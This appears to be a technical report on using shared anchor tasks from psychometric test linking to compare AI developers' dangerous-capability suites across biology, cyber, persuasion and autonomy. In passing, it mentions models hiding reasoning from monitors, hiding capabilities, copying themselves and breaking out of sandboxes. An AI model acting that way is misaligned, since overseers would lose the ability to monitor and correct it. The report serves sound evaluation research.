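# Choosing the Content of Shared Anchor Tasks When AI Developers' Hazard Suites Weight Domains Differently

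## What shared anchor tasks do

Anchor tasks are tasks shared by two or more otherwise different tests. Because every group of test-takers attempts them, evaluators can use the results to compare the groups and express scores from one test on the scale of another. The method comes from educational testing. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, traces it to the SAT, the American college admissions test, which first used anchor questions this way in 1941.

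Each AI developer measures its models' dangerous capabilities with its own set of tasks, called a hazard suite, which covers several content areas, or domains, such as biology, cyber, persuasion and autonomy (acting for long stretches without human help). Suppose developer 1 announces that its models solve 60% of its suite on average, and developer 2 announces 66% on a different suite. Developer 2's models may be more dangerous, or its tasks may just be easier. *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) describes the same problem with a 40-question exam whose average score rises from 27 in one year to 30 in another, on different questions. Either the pupils improved, the exam got easier, or both, and the two averages alone can't show which.

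Rescaling each developer's scores so that its average model gets, say, 50 would make the comparison worse, because it would erase any overall difference between the two developers, which the comparison is meant to measure. Kolen gives the example of an exam held in February and August, with each sitting rescaled to a mean of 50. A candidate who knows that the August group is stronger can expect a higher score by sitting the exam in February.

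### The anchor design and its formula

The standard solution is a design that psychometricians call nonequivalent groups with anchor test, or NEAT. Developer 1's models take suite X and developer 2's models take suite Y. Both groups also take the anchor block, a set of tasks that appears in both suites. ("Nonequivalent" means only that nobody assumes the two groups are equally able.) Since the anchor tasks are identical, any difference in scores on them must come from the models. The suites must account for whatever part of the 6-point difference the models don't explain.

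The simplest calculation is mean linking. Linking is the general word for any statistical method that expresses scores from one suite on the scale of another, and the "mean" version matches averages only. It starts from the rule that, for one and the same group of models, a score so many points above the average on X corresponds to a score equally far above the average on Y. A score x on suite X then becomes

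x − M_X1 + M_Y1

where M_X1 is the mean of developer 1's models on X and M_Y1 is their mean on Y. The trouble is that developer 1's models never took Y, so M_Y1 is missing. The anchor fills the hole. Start with M_Y2, the mean of developer 2's models on Y, and add the lead that developer 1's models showed on the anchor block, A_1 − A_2, where A_1 and A_2 are the two groups' anchor means. The score x becomes

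x − M_X1 + M_Y2 + (A_1 − A_2)

with everything in the same unit, here the percentage of tasks solved.

Some invented figures for a single domain, cyber, show the formula at work:

| | Own cyber tasks | Anchor block |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1's models | 60% (suite X) | 55% |
| Developer 2's models | 66% (suite Y) | 50% |

Developer 1's models lead developer 2's by 5 points on the shared tasks. Developer 2's models averaged 66% on suite Y, so developer 1's would have averaged an estimated 71% on it. They averaged 60% on suite X, so Y looks 11 points easier. Linking therefore adds 11 points to each X score to put it on the Y scale, and a model that solved 64% of X gets a linked score of 75%. This turns developer 2's 6-point lead in the raw averages into a 5-point lead for developer 1.

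Kolen's own example has the same structure. One group averages 72 on Form 1 of a 100-question test, another averages 77 on Form 2, and on 20 common questions they score 65% and 75%. The second group scores 10 percentage points higher on the common questions but only 5 points higher on its form, so Form 2 appears to be 5 points harder. Kolen calls this reasoning a considerable oversimplification and illustrates the problem with the Tucker method, which uses regression to predict full-test scores from anchor scores. If that method estimates that the groups are 4 points apart on the full forms, not 10, then the second group would have scored 76 on Form 1, and the same four averages now imply that Form 2 is one point easier.

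Another refinement, chained linking, converts X scores to the anchor scale and then anchor scores to the Y scale, matching both means and standard deviations at each step. When all the standard deviations are equal, it reduces to the formula above. Otherwise, it multiplies the anchor gap by the ratio of the standard deviation on Y to the standard deviation on the anchor among developer 2's models. These refinements matter in practice, but they all convert an anchor gap into a suite gap.

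Everything turns on that last step. Mean linking assumes that

A_1 − A_2 = M_Y1 − M_Y2

or in words, that the gap seen on the anchor equals the gap that would appear if both groups took the whole suite. An error here passes straight through: if the anchor overstates developer 1's lead by 3 points, every linked score is 3 points too high. For the conversion to hold for developer 2's models too, the gap has to be the same on suite X. And the data from the design can't test either equality, because each involves a mean that nobody observed. Moses lists such invariance assumptions as part of the price of the design, and Kolen says flatly that no statistical procedure fully corrects for groups that differ.

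### An anchor as a miniature of the test

If the assumption can't be tested from the data, the next best option is to build the anchor block so that the assumption is likely to hold. The traditional advice is to make the anchor what Kolen calls a "mini version" of the whole test, in both content and statistical characteristics. Matching the content and matching the statistical characteristics guard against different failures.

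Content representativeness is the degree to which the anchor block has the same content mix (each domain's share of the total score) as the suite it stands for. A suite that is 40% biology needs an anchor that is 40% biology, because the gap between two groups can vary by domain and the total score is a weighted average across domains. An anchor with different weights can therefore show a different gap. In another of Kolen's examples, two groups with equal totals look 5 points apart on the anchor.

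Statistical representativeness concerns difficulty: how hard the anchor tasks are on average, and how widely their difficulty is spread. To see why this matters it helps to have a model of how ability and difficulty produce a score. The usual one comes from item response theory (IRT), a family of models that predict success on a task from the test-taker's ability and the task's difficulty. In the basic logistic version, a model with ability θ solves a task with probability

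P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the task's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When θ equals b, the chance is 50%. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, fit this curve to language models' answers on individual questions, with one more number per question for the chance of getting it right by luck.

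If two models have abilities 1 and 0, and a is 1, they succeed 62% and 38% of the time on tasks of difficulty 0.5, a gap of 24 points. On tasks of difficulty 4, they succeed about 5% and 2% of the time, a gap of 3 points, even though their abilities haven't changed. An anchor block of very hard tasks, linked by percentages, would therefore badly understate the gap on a suite of moderately difficult tasks, so the block's average difficulty should be close to the suite's. The spread of difficulty matters less. Moses reports that the current recommendation is similar average difficulty but not necessarily equal spread, based partly on simulations by Sinharay and Holland.

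A wrong content mix is a worse failure than a wrong difficulty level because it can put the weaker group ahead. An anchor that is too easy or too hard shrinks or stretches the gap between groups, but the stronger group stays ahead as long as all the tasks depend on one ability and the groups have similar spreads of it. Both kinds of mismatch occurred in a British examination for physicians. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2* reports that the anchor questions were easier than the rest of the exam. It also reports that they were somewhat harder for candidates from outside the UK, while the remaining questions were somewhat easier for them. The second finding is more worrying because it means the gap between the groups was different on the anchor than on the remaining questions. The paper leaves open how this affected the final scores.

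The same logistic curve works for whole benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give each AI model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and fit these to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit (adding a constant to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged), so they fix it using one benchmark, WinoGrande. They link the other benchmarks through models tested on several benchmarks, which serve the same purpose as shared tasks in the anchor design. They therefore drop models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

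A single ability is a strong assumption. If it were true of hazard suites, the content of anchor tasks wouldn't matter, and a block made entirely of cyber tasks could link biology scores well, provided the tasks' difficulties were known. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't capture what AI models can do. They chose to use one for simplicity, and it still predicts most benchmark scores fairly well. But an anchor block needs more than a decent average fit, because a link compares two particular groups of models, and one developer's models may all score above the prediction or all score below it.

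### Equating and weaker kinds of linking

It is also worth being clear about what a linked score may claim. The strictest kind of linking is equating, after which scores from the two tests are interchangeable and can stand in for each other for any purpose. Moses lists six requirements for it:

- Both tests measure the same thing.
- Test-takers sit them under the same conditions.
- Both are highly, and equally, reliable.
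- At any level of ability, it makes no difference to a test-taker which test they take.
- The conversion comes out the same whichever group it is estimated on (population invariance).
- Converting from X to Y and back again returns the original score.

Mean linking passes the last of these, since it only adds a constant. Two hazard suites with different weights for biology and cyber fail the first, and tend to fail most of the others too. A developer whose models are unusually good at cyber tasks is not indifferent between a suite that is half cyber and one that is a tenth cyber. No formula repairs this because, as Kolen puts it, "equating adjusts for differences in difficulty-not for differences in content." Lin, Dorans and Weeks (2016), in *Linking Composite Scores*, likewise advise against equating tests whose content is structured differently.

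The remaining link is weaker, like the one between the SAT and the ACT. It puts the scores on comparable scales for the group that supplied the data, under the conditions in which that group took the tests, and it may not carry over to other groups. Suppose developer 2 has decided that a model scoring 70% on suite Y needs extra safeguards, and a developer 1 model has a linked score of 75%. That model has done about as well, relative to the other models in the link, as a model that scores 75% on Y. But it may have used quite different skills to get there, so it hasn't crossed the threshold in the sense developer 2 meant.

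### How AI models differ from pupils

The psychometric methods carry over to AI, but two facts about the test-takers change how to use them. The first is that the groups are tiny. The ACT data in Kolen's module come from over 3,000 examinees, whereas a developer may have only five models worth including. If one of the five is better at everything, it doesn't distort the linked scores, because it raises M_X1 and A_1 together and the two cancel in the formula. But if one model scores 20 points higher on the anchor block than its general ability would suggest, A_1 rises by 4 points, and so does every linked score. In a group of 3,000, the same discrepancy in one examinee would move the mean by less than a hundredth of a point.

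The second fact is that any model can in principle be run on any task. Pupils get tired, learn from practice and have limited exam time, so it is rarely feasible to have all of them answer every question. Language models don't have these limits. Li and colleagues split each benchmark's questions into as many as 50 subsets, estimate difficulties separately in each, and then align the subsets using the same few thousand models' results on all of them, so the models serve as the anchor. Psychometricians call this a single-group design. Applied to hazard suites, it would remove the crucial assumption, because running developer 1's models on suite Y would measure M_Y1 directly.

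A developer may be unwilling to hand its biology tasks to a competitor, or to let a competitor's staff test an unreleased model. An anchor block requires much less access, since the parties only have to share the block.

The developers have to run the anchor tasks the same way, though. Ho and colleagues point out that benchmark scores often depend heavily on the prompt, on the scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and take several steps) and on how much computing power the model can use for an answer. If developer 1 gives its models ten attempts at each anchor task and developer 2 gives one, A_1 − A_2 is partly a difference in procedure, which the formula will count as a difference between models.

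In the late 1990s, the US Congress asked the National Research Council whether questions from a national test could be inserted into the states' differing tests to give every pupil a comparable national score. The Council's *Embedding Questions* (1999) concluded that such scores would probably be imprecise and biased wherever content or administration differed substantially, and that it would be sounder to give the whole national test under identical conditions everywhere. This conclusion concerned individual pupils' scores. The Council left the question open for group averages, which mean linking uses, but cautioned that averaging reduces random error without reducing differences that affect a whole group in the same way. An easy precaution for AI developers is to run the anchor block as a separate session, with the same scaffold, number of attempts and computing budget for every model.

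## Recording what each developer's suite covers

Building a miniature of two suites requires knowing what is in them, so the first step is to make a content table with one row for each domain and one column for each suite. Each cell gives the share of the suite's total score that comes from that domain. To fill in the table, the person making the comparison has to choose a list of domains, assign every task to one of them, decide what to do with tasks that fit two, count the tasks in each domain, and turn the counts into weights.

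### One list of domains

The list has to fit every suite, so it can't be based on one developer's own categories. A good candidate is the list of systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code names four: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. These correspond roughly to cyber, biology, persuasion and autonomy.

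Two large developers already use these headings. All four appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, where the company explains how it meets the Code and a similar Californian law. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, outside groups tested that model in the same four areas. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.)

"CBRN" is wider than "biology", but the difference is small in practice. OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats and prioritizes biological evaluations, so chemical tasks can go in the biology row. "Loss of control" is a much looser heading. OpenAI uses it to cover self-improvement, deception and the evasion of human controls, while Anthropic assesses automated AI research separately from misalignment. Speeding up a training program and hiding one's reasoning from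 a monitor are different skills, so each should have its own row if a suite has plenty of tasks for both.

Cyber may need splitting too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes vulnerability discovery (finding weaknesses in software) from exploit development (turning a known weakness into an attack). Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploit development but found it unclear how much better the model was at discovery. With a single cyber row, an anchor block made only of exploit development tasks would look like a perfect match for a suite that is half discovery. But very fine rows end up with three tasks each, which no anchor block can represent reliably.

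### Assigning the tasks

The Code names the four risks but doesn't specify which skills belong to each, so Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) made their own grouping in *Bench-2-CoP*. They sorted 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks into the Code's list of capabilities and propensities (behavioural tendencies), then grouped those categories under the risks. By their count, 88.2% of the questions bear on harmful manipulation, but that figure includes every question that tests for hallucination or social bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, test the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

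So the weight of one domain can be 88% or 0.3%, depending on the rule for assigning tasks to domains. The comparer should write the rule down before anyone counts the tasks, and apply the same rule to every suite. For hazard suites, it makes sense to classify each task by the capability that would do the harm. Under that rule, a persuasion task requires the model to try to change what somebody believes or does, so a question about a common misconception doesn't count as persuasion.

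Prandi and colleagues' procedure is a useful model for the sorting. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions. Several of them labelled the same fifth of the sample and settled their disagreements by discussion. The team then compared three language models' labels with the experts' and used the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort the full set. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A hazard suite of a few hundred tasks is small enough for people to sort in full. If a developer won't show its tasks to outsiders, its own staff have to sort them, and both developers' staff should first label the same few dozen harmless examples to check that they interpret the rule the same way.

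Some tasks fit two domains. Prandi and colleagues let a question count in several categories, so their category totals add up to more than 212,000, well above the number of questions. This works for checking whether any question covers a risk, but not for calculating domain weights, which must sum to 1.

Suppose suite X has 200 tasks: 80 in biology, 50 in cyber, 30 in autonomy, 20 in persuasion, and 20 long network attacks that belong to both cyber and autonomy. If the attacks count as cyber, the weights are 35% for cyber and 15% for autonomy. If they count as autonomy, cyber and autonomy each get 25%. If each attack counts as half a task in each of the two domains, the weights are 30% for cyber and 20% for autonomy.

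A reasonable default is to look at why models fail. If they know the techniques but lose track of the plan after two hours, the task belongs under autonomy. When the records of failed attempts don't settle it, the comparer can split the tasks in half and repeat the later calculations with both extremes. With the attacks split, and with an invented suite Y for comparison, the content table looks like this:

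| Domain | Suite X: tasks | w_X | Suite Y: tasks | w_Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 80 | 40% | 30 | 20% |
| Cyber | 60 | 30% | 75 | 50% |
| Autonomy | 40 | 20% | 30 | 20% |
| Persuasion | 20 | 10% | 15 | 10% |
| Total | 200 | 100% | 150 | 100% |

### Nominal and effective weights

The percentages in this table are nominal weights, meaning each domain's share of the tasks or points. They depend on how the suite calculates its total score, so the table should follow the same rule. For example, the cyber benchmarks Cybench and CyberGym have 40 and 1,507 tasks. If the total pools all the tasks, CyberGym counts almost 38 times as much as Cybench, but if it averages the two benchmark scores, they count equally. In Prandi and colleagues' data, questions about a model's tendency to use its capabilities harmfully made up about 1% of all the questions, but 12% when the researchers averaged the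 percentages across benchmarks.

A count of tasks also doesn't reflect how much work each one involves. Outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and Anthropic reports that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to work out and test the ideas the model found. A plain count gives that problem the same weight as one multiple-choice question about virology. A developer could spend most of its testing budget on autonomy even though autonomy tasks make up only 5% of its suite.

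A domain's effective weight is the share of the variation in total scores that it causes. If S_d is a model's score in domain d and T is its total, the effective weight is

e_d = w_d × Cov(S_d, T) / Var(T)

where Var(T) is the variance of the totals across models (the standard deviation squared) and the covariance Cov(S_d, T) measures how far the domain score and the total rise and fall together. Effective weights sum to 1, like nominal ones. A domain can even have a negative effective weight, if the models that do well in it do badly overall.

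In an invented example, a suite has 25% of its tasks in each of four domains. The models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points in cyber, 12 in autonomy and 4 in both biology and persuasion, and the correlation between any two domains is 0.5. The equal nominal weights cancel out, so each domain contributes its own variance plus its covariances with the other three. A covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations. Cyber's variance is 20² = 400, and its covariances are 0.5 × 20 × 12 = 120 with autonomy and 0.5 × 20 × 4 = 40 with each of biology and persuasion, for a total of 600.

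| Domain | Nominal weight | Standard deviation | Contribution | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 25% | 4 | 88 | 8% |
| Cyber | 25% | 20 | 600 | 55% |
| Autonomy | 25% | 12 | 312 | 29% |
| Persuasion | 25% | 4 | 88 | 8% |

Cyber tasks make up a quarter of the suite but supply over half of the variation in the total score, while another domain with the same share of tasks supplies a twelfth. Ranking models by this total therefore mostly ranks them by cyber skill.

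Differences in units can produce the same distortion. Anthropic reports two autonomy tests on three successive models, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. In one, the models sped up a language-model training program by factors of 16.53, 34 and 51.91. In the other, they wrote compilers that passed 69.37%, 65.83% and 77.2% of the complex tests. Averaging the two raw numbers would give each test a nominal weight of 50%, but the speedup would supply about 79% of the variation because it has no ceiling. The comparer should put scores on a common scale before adding them.

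Tasks lose effective weight when models reach the ceiling on them. Anthropic no longer reports the tasks in this group that have scores between 0 and 1, because they don't separate recent generations of models. Epoch AI likewise finds that Mythos Preview essentially saturates Cybench and CyberGym. If every current model solves a quarter of the tasks in a suite, those tasks have a nominal weight of 25% but an effective weight of nearly zero.

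Mean linking works with averages, so its formula uses the nominal weights, written w_X and w_Y. The effective weights show which domains the ranking of models depends on, but they vary with the group of models that took the suite, and with five models they are very rough. If the five are successive generations from one developer, the domain where that developer has improved fastest will tend to have the largest effective weight.

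### What each developer treats as a threshold

The table is harder to fill in for real suites, because many tasks are internal and the public documents don't give a full count by domain. The documents do show how each developer treats a domain. A developer may set a formal threshold (a level of capability that triggers safeguards or a decision about release), only report results, or leave the domain out.

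| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (framework of September 2025) | Meta (framework of February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Cyber | Threshold | Reports results, apart from its scaling policy | Threshold | Threshold |
| Autonomy | Threshold for AI self-improvement | Threshold for automated AI research | Threshold for automated AI research | None |
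| Persuasion | Names the risk, sets no tiers | Reports a test of influence campaigns | Threshold | None |

The developers differ most on persuasion, and OpenAI has changed its own position. The beta version of its Preparedness Framework tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion, and model autonomy. The current version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, tracks three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it tracks a capability when the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Axios reports in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) that OpenAI also added research categories at that time, such as a model's ability to hide its capabilities or copy itself.

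OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework still includes harmful manipulation among its four risks, but it defines three capability tiers for each of the other risks and none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing before release. An OpenAI suite will therefore probably contain few persuasion tasks, or none. The tiers for loss of control are also exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

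Anthropic tests persuasion, but outside its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the document that contains its thresholds. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the results under the RSP concern chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment. A separate part on the model's behaviour as an agent describes a test of how well it can plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better on this test than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of Anthropic's system card from November 2026, has the same arrangement in its contents list, with influence campaigns under agentic safety and cyber in a section of its own.

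A developer can limit a model's release because of its capabilities in a domain that has no formal threshold. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its cyber skills, and states that the RSP didn't require this. So "reports results" in the table doesn't mean the developer gives the domain little weight.

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Both companies have released new models since, so the comparer needs to check which framework version applied to each model.

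Every entry needs a date because the frameworks keep changing. Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the critical level in cyber.

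These developers mostly make decisions one domain at a time and publish no overall hazard score. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* places that model at the Critical level for cybersecurity without averaging across domains. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 extra biological safeguards while treating it as able to help with known weapons but not novel ones. The weights in a total score are therefore often chosen by the person comparing the suites. Someone who pools all the tasks in a suite and reports the percentage solved has also chosen weights, even if unintentionally, and should state and justify them.

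Much of the evidence behind these decisions never becomes a task score. For biology, Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview included expert red teaming (specialists probing the model for dangerous help) and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. OpenAI bases its final decision on what it calls a holistic judgment. An anchor block can link only evidence from repeatable, scored tasks, so the table should cover only those tasks.

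### Tasks that developers already share

The developers' suites share far more material on cyber than on any other domain. The best existing candidate for an anchor is CyScenarioBench, a benchmark from the AI security company Irregular in which a model must carry out a cyber operation from start to finish. Epoch collected results for models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google and confirmed with Irregular that the labs' numbers are comparable. Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both scored 0%.

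The two zeros are a problem for linking because only complete runs count, so a model that gets through nine tenths of an attack scores the same as one that fails at the first step. Muse Spark and Gemini 3 Pro may differ a lot in cyber skill, but this benchmark can't show it. An anchor would also need easier tasks from the same domain.

Developers that name the same benchmark may run different tasks or set different conditions. OpenAI runs 34 of the 40 environments in CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, and doesn't give its models the source code or a description of the weakness. For its capture-the-flag exercises, where a model breaks into a system to find a hidden string, OpenAI uses a filtered subset of a public benchmark and counts a success if any of up to 12 attempts works. Most of the other cyber scores that Epoch collected are based on one attempt.

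The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) avoids most of this by testing several developers' models itself. On Cooling Tower, one of its simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it. When an outside body runs the same tasks on everyone's models, the comparison is a single-group design and needs no anchor, at least for the domains that the body tests.

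The shared cyber tasks also have a content bias. Most of the about fifteen benchmarks that Epoch combined into a cyber index measure exploit development, and only one focuses explicitly on defence. As of June 2026, Epoch knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic has since published results from its own test, described in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. The test would fill the gap only if other developers ran it too.

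The closest equivalent in biology is the set of tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Prandi and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of five developers and found SecureBio's tests in use at OpenAI and Anthropic, but not at Meta, Microsoft or Google. A link between OpenAI's and Anthropic's suites could start with these tests. The uplift trials are a poor source of anchor tasks because repeating one means recruiting people again for every model.

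METR, a nonprofit that runs its own tasks on models from several developers, has most of the common material for autonomy. METR examined Mythos Preview before its release, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that METR's findings on AI research agreed with Anthropic's own. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and according to Help Net Security, METR and AISI both tested the model behind it. METR's tasks could anchor the autonomy row if developers also ran them in-house under the same conditions.

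Persuasion has the fewest shared tasks. Anthropic uses its own influence-campaign test, and OpenAI prefers monitoring. The groups that tested Mythos Preview for harmful manipulation may be the best source of tasks that several developers could accept. An anchor block built from existing tasks would therefore be mostly cyber, and mostly exploit development within cyber, however the developers' suites weight the domains.

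General public benchmarks can't make up the difference. Prandi and colleagues sorted six of them, which cover knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and social bias. Among nearly 195,000 questions, they found 31 on offensive cyber skills, 17 on CBRN and 5 on autonomy, and none on evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. These counts cover only a selection of popular public benchmarks in 2025, not the developers' hazard suites, which contain the kinds of tasks that the six lack.

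### Anthropic's link to a public index

Anthropic has already tried to join its internal benchmarks to a public scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the IRT method of Ho and colleagues. Anthropic added its own test results to Epoch's public data and fitted the two sets together with a copy of Epoch's method, so that they would share one scale of difficulty. The combined data covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's set, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly from Anthropic's.

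In a dataset that lopsided, only the few benchmarks and models that appear in both halves connect them. Anthropic warns that because this overlap is sparse, its scores are not directly comparable to Epoch's public ones. The day after publishing the system card, it renamed its version the Anthropic ECI to avoid confusion.

The fit gives every model and benchmark a score, however weakly they are connected, so a complete table of scores doesn't show that the link is sound. Anthropic estimated its error bars by repeating the fit 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. This shows how much the scores depend on which benchmarks are included. But if the few overlapping benchmarks were nearly all about coding, for example, most of the refits would share that bias, and the error bars could be narrow even if the link was inaccurate.

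Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. It writes that a different but equally reasonable selection could emphasize or downplay Mythos Preview's strengths. It used the benchmarks it regularly tracks and acknowledges that these are also a selection. The index measures general capability rather than hazard, but its content weights, like those of a pooled hazard suite, were determined by what the developer happened to be testing.

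## Calculating the bias from a mismatched anchor

The bias that a mismatched anchor adds to the linked scores depends on how far its content mix is from the suite's and how much the gap between the two developers' models varies across domains. Under mean linking, a short formula combines these two factors.

### Deriving the formula

Mean linking adds A_1 − A_2, developer 1's lead on the anchor, in place of M_Y1 − M_Y2, the lead that developer 1's models would have on the whole of suite Y. Every linked score is therefore wrong by

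(A_1 − A_2) − (M_Y1 − M_Y2)

The next step is to split both leads by domain. The domain gap, written δ_d, is the mean score of developer 1's models minus that of developer 2's models on the same tasks in domain d. If developer 1's models solve 50% of the cyber tasks and developer 2's solve 40%, the cyber gap is 10 points. The gap is negative where developer 2's models do better.

A total score is a weighted average of domain scores, so the gap between two totals is the same weighted average of the domain gaps. Domain d has a share v_d of the anchor block and a share w_Y,d of suite Y. Adding up over all the domains, which is what Σ stands for, gives

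A_1 − A_2 = Σ v_d δ_d

M_Y1 − M_Y2 = Σ w_Y,d δ_d

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives the bias:

bias = Σ (v_d − w_Y,d) δ_d

Each domain contributes its surplus or shortfall in the anchor, multiplied by its gap. If the total is positive, the anchor overstates developer 1's lead and the linked scores are too high.

Kolen's example of two equal groups that look 5 points apart is an easy check. His test is half Type I questions and half Type II, while three quarters of the anchor questions are Type I. Group A gets 70% of Type I and 80% of Type II right, group B gets 80% and 70%, and both average 75% on the test. Group A scores 10 points lower than group B on Type I and 10 points higher on Type II, so the bias is 0.25 × (−10) + (−0.25) × 10 = −5 points. This matches the anchor averages of 72.5% for group A and 77.5% for group B.

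### Assumptions behind the formula

The total has to be a weighted sum of domain scores. The percentage of all tasks solved qualifies, but a rule like "report the worst domain" doesn't, since most domains then have no effect on the total. The tasks also need a common unit, so that a 5-point lead means the same on the anchor as on the suite.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the anchor tasks are typical of their domain. They needn't be exactly as hard as the suite's tasks, but the gap between the two developers' models has to be the same on both. If the gap on the anchor's tasks in domain d exceeds the gap on the suite's tasks in that domain by ε_d, the formula gains a second sum:

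bias = Σ (v_d − w_Y,d) δ_d + Σ v_d ε_d

Suppose cyber makes up 20% of both the suite and the anchor, but all the anchor's cyber tasks are about exploit development. If developer 1's models lead by 16 points on those tasks and by 10 points on the suite's cyber tasks, the second sum is 0.20 × (16 − 10) = 1.2 points, even though the content table shows a perfect match. Anchor tasks that are too hard cause the opposite error, because they shrink the gap.

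*Linear Equating Models for the Common-item Nonequivalent-Populations Design* (Kolen and Brennan, 1987) describes a similar assumption in the Levine method, a standard linking method. The Levine method assumes that the anchor and the full test measure the same thing, meaning that their scores would correlate perfectly without measurement error. In the calculations below, every ε_d is zero, so the only bias comes from the content mix.

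### A worked example

The suites and scores below are invented, and the suites' content mixes differ more than those in the earlier content table. For simplicity, each domain's tasks are equally hard in both suites.

| Domain | w_X | w_Y | Developer 1's models | Developer 2's models | Domain gap δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 40% | 20% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Cyber | 40% | 20% | 50% | 40% | +10 |
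| Autonomy | 15% | 40% | 40% | 45% | −5 |
| Persuasion | 5% | 20% | 60% | 60% | 0 |

On X's content, developer 1's models lead by 0.40 × 10 − 0.15 × 5 = 3.25 points. On Y's content, the lead is 0.20 × 10 − 0.40 × 5 = 0. So whether developer 1's models are ahead depends on which suite's mix defines the total, and neither answer is wrong.

In practice, the comparer doesn't know the full table. Developer 1's models have taken X and averaged 49%, developer 2's models have taken Y and averaged 48%, and both have taken the anchor. If the anchor has X's mix, developer 1's models lead by 3.25 points on it, and linking adds −49 + 48 + 3.25 = 2.25 points to each X score. This puts developer 1's average at 51.25% on the Y scale, which is 3.25 points too high, because those models would average 48% if they took Y. If developer 2 requires extra safeguards at 50%, a typical developer 1 model would appear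 to cross that threshold when its score on Y would be 2 points below it.

An anchor with Y's mix shows no lead for developer 1's models, so linking subtracts 1 point from their average on X and gets 48% on Y, which is correct. The same anchor gives a wrong result when the comparer converts scores from Y to X. Developer 2's average of 48% on Y becomes 49% on the X scale, although those models would average only 45.75% on X. The converted score is 3.25 points too high because the anchor doesn't measure the lead that developer 1's models have on X's content.

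The observed averages do not reveal either error. Kolen and Brennan show that the raw difference between two groups on two forms is the sum of a part due to the forms and a part due to the groups. A content mismatch moves points from one part to the other without changing the sum. In their example, from a real 125-question test with 30 common questions, the new group averaged 95.70 on the new form and the old group averaged 96.80 on the old form, a difference of −1.10. The regression-based Tucker method attributes −2.99 to the new form being harder and +1.89 to the new group being more able. If the anchor had overstated the new group's lead by a point, the split would have been −3.99 and +2.89, which still adds up to −1.10.

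### When the bias is zero

If the anchor has exactly the suite's mix, every v_d − w_Y,d is zero, so the bias is zero whatever the domain gaps are. Matching the mix is the only safeguard that doesn't depend on which models are compared.

The bias is also zero if the gap is the same in every domain. Both sets of shares sum to 1, so the differences v_d − w_Y,d sum to zero, and so do their products with a constant gap. Adding a constant to every domain gap therefore leaves the bias unchanged, so the bias depends on how the gaps differ between domains, not on their overall size. If developer 1's models improved by 30 points in all four domains, their lead would grow to 33.25 points on X's content and 30 on Y's, and an anchor with X's mix would still be 3.25 points too high for Y.

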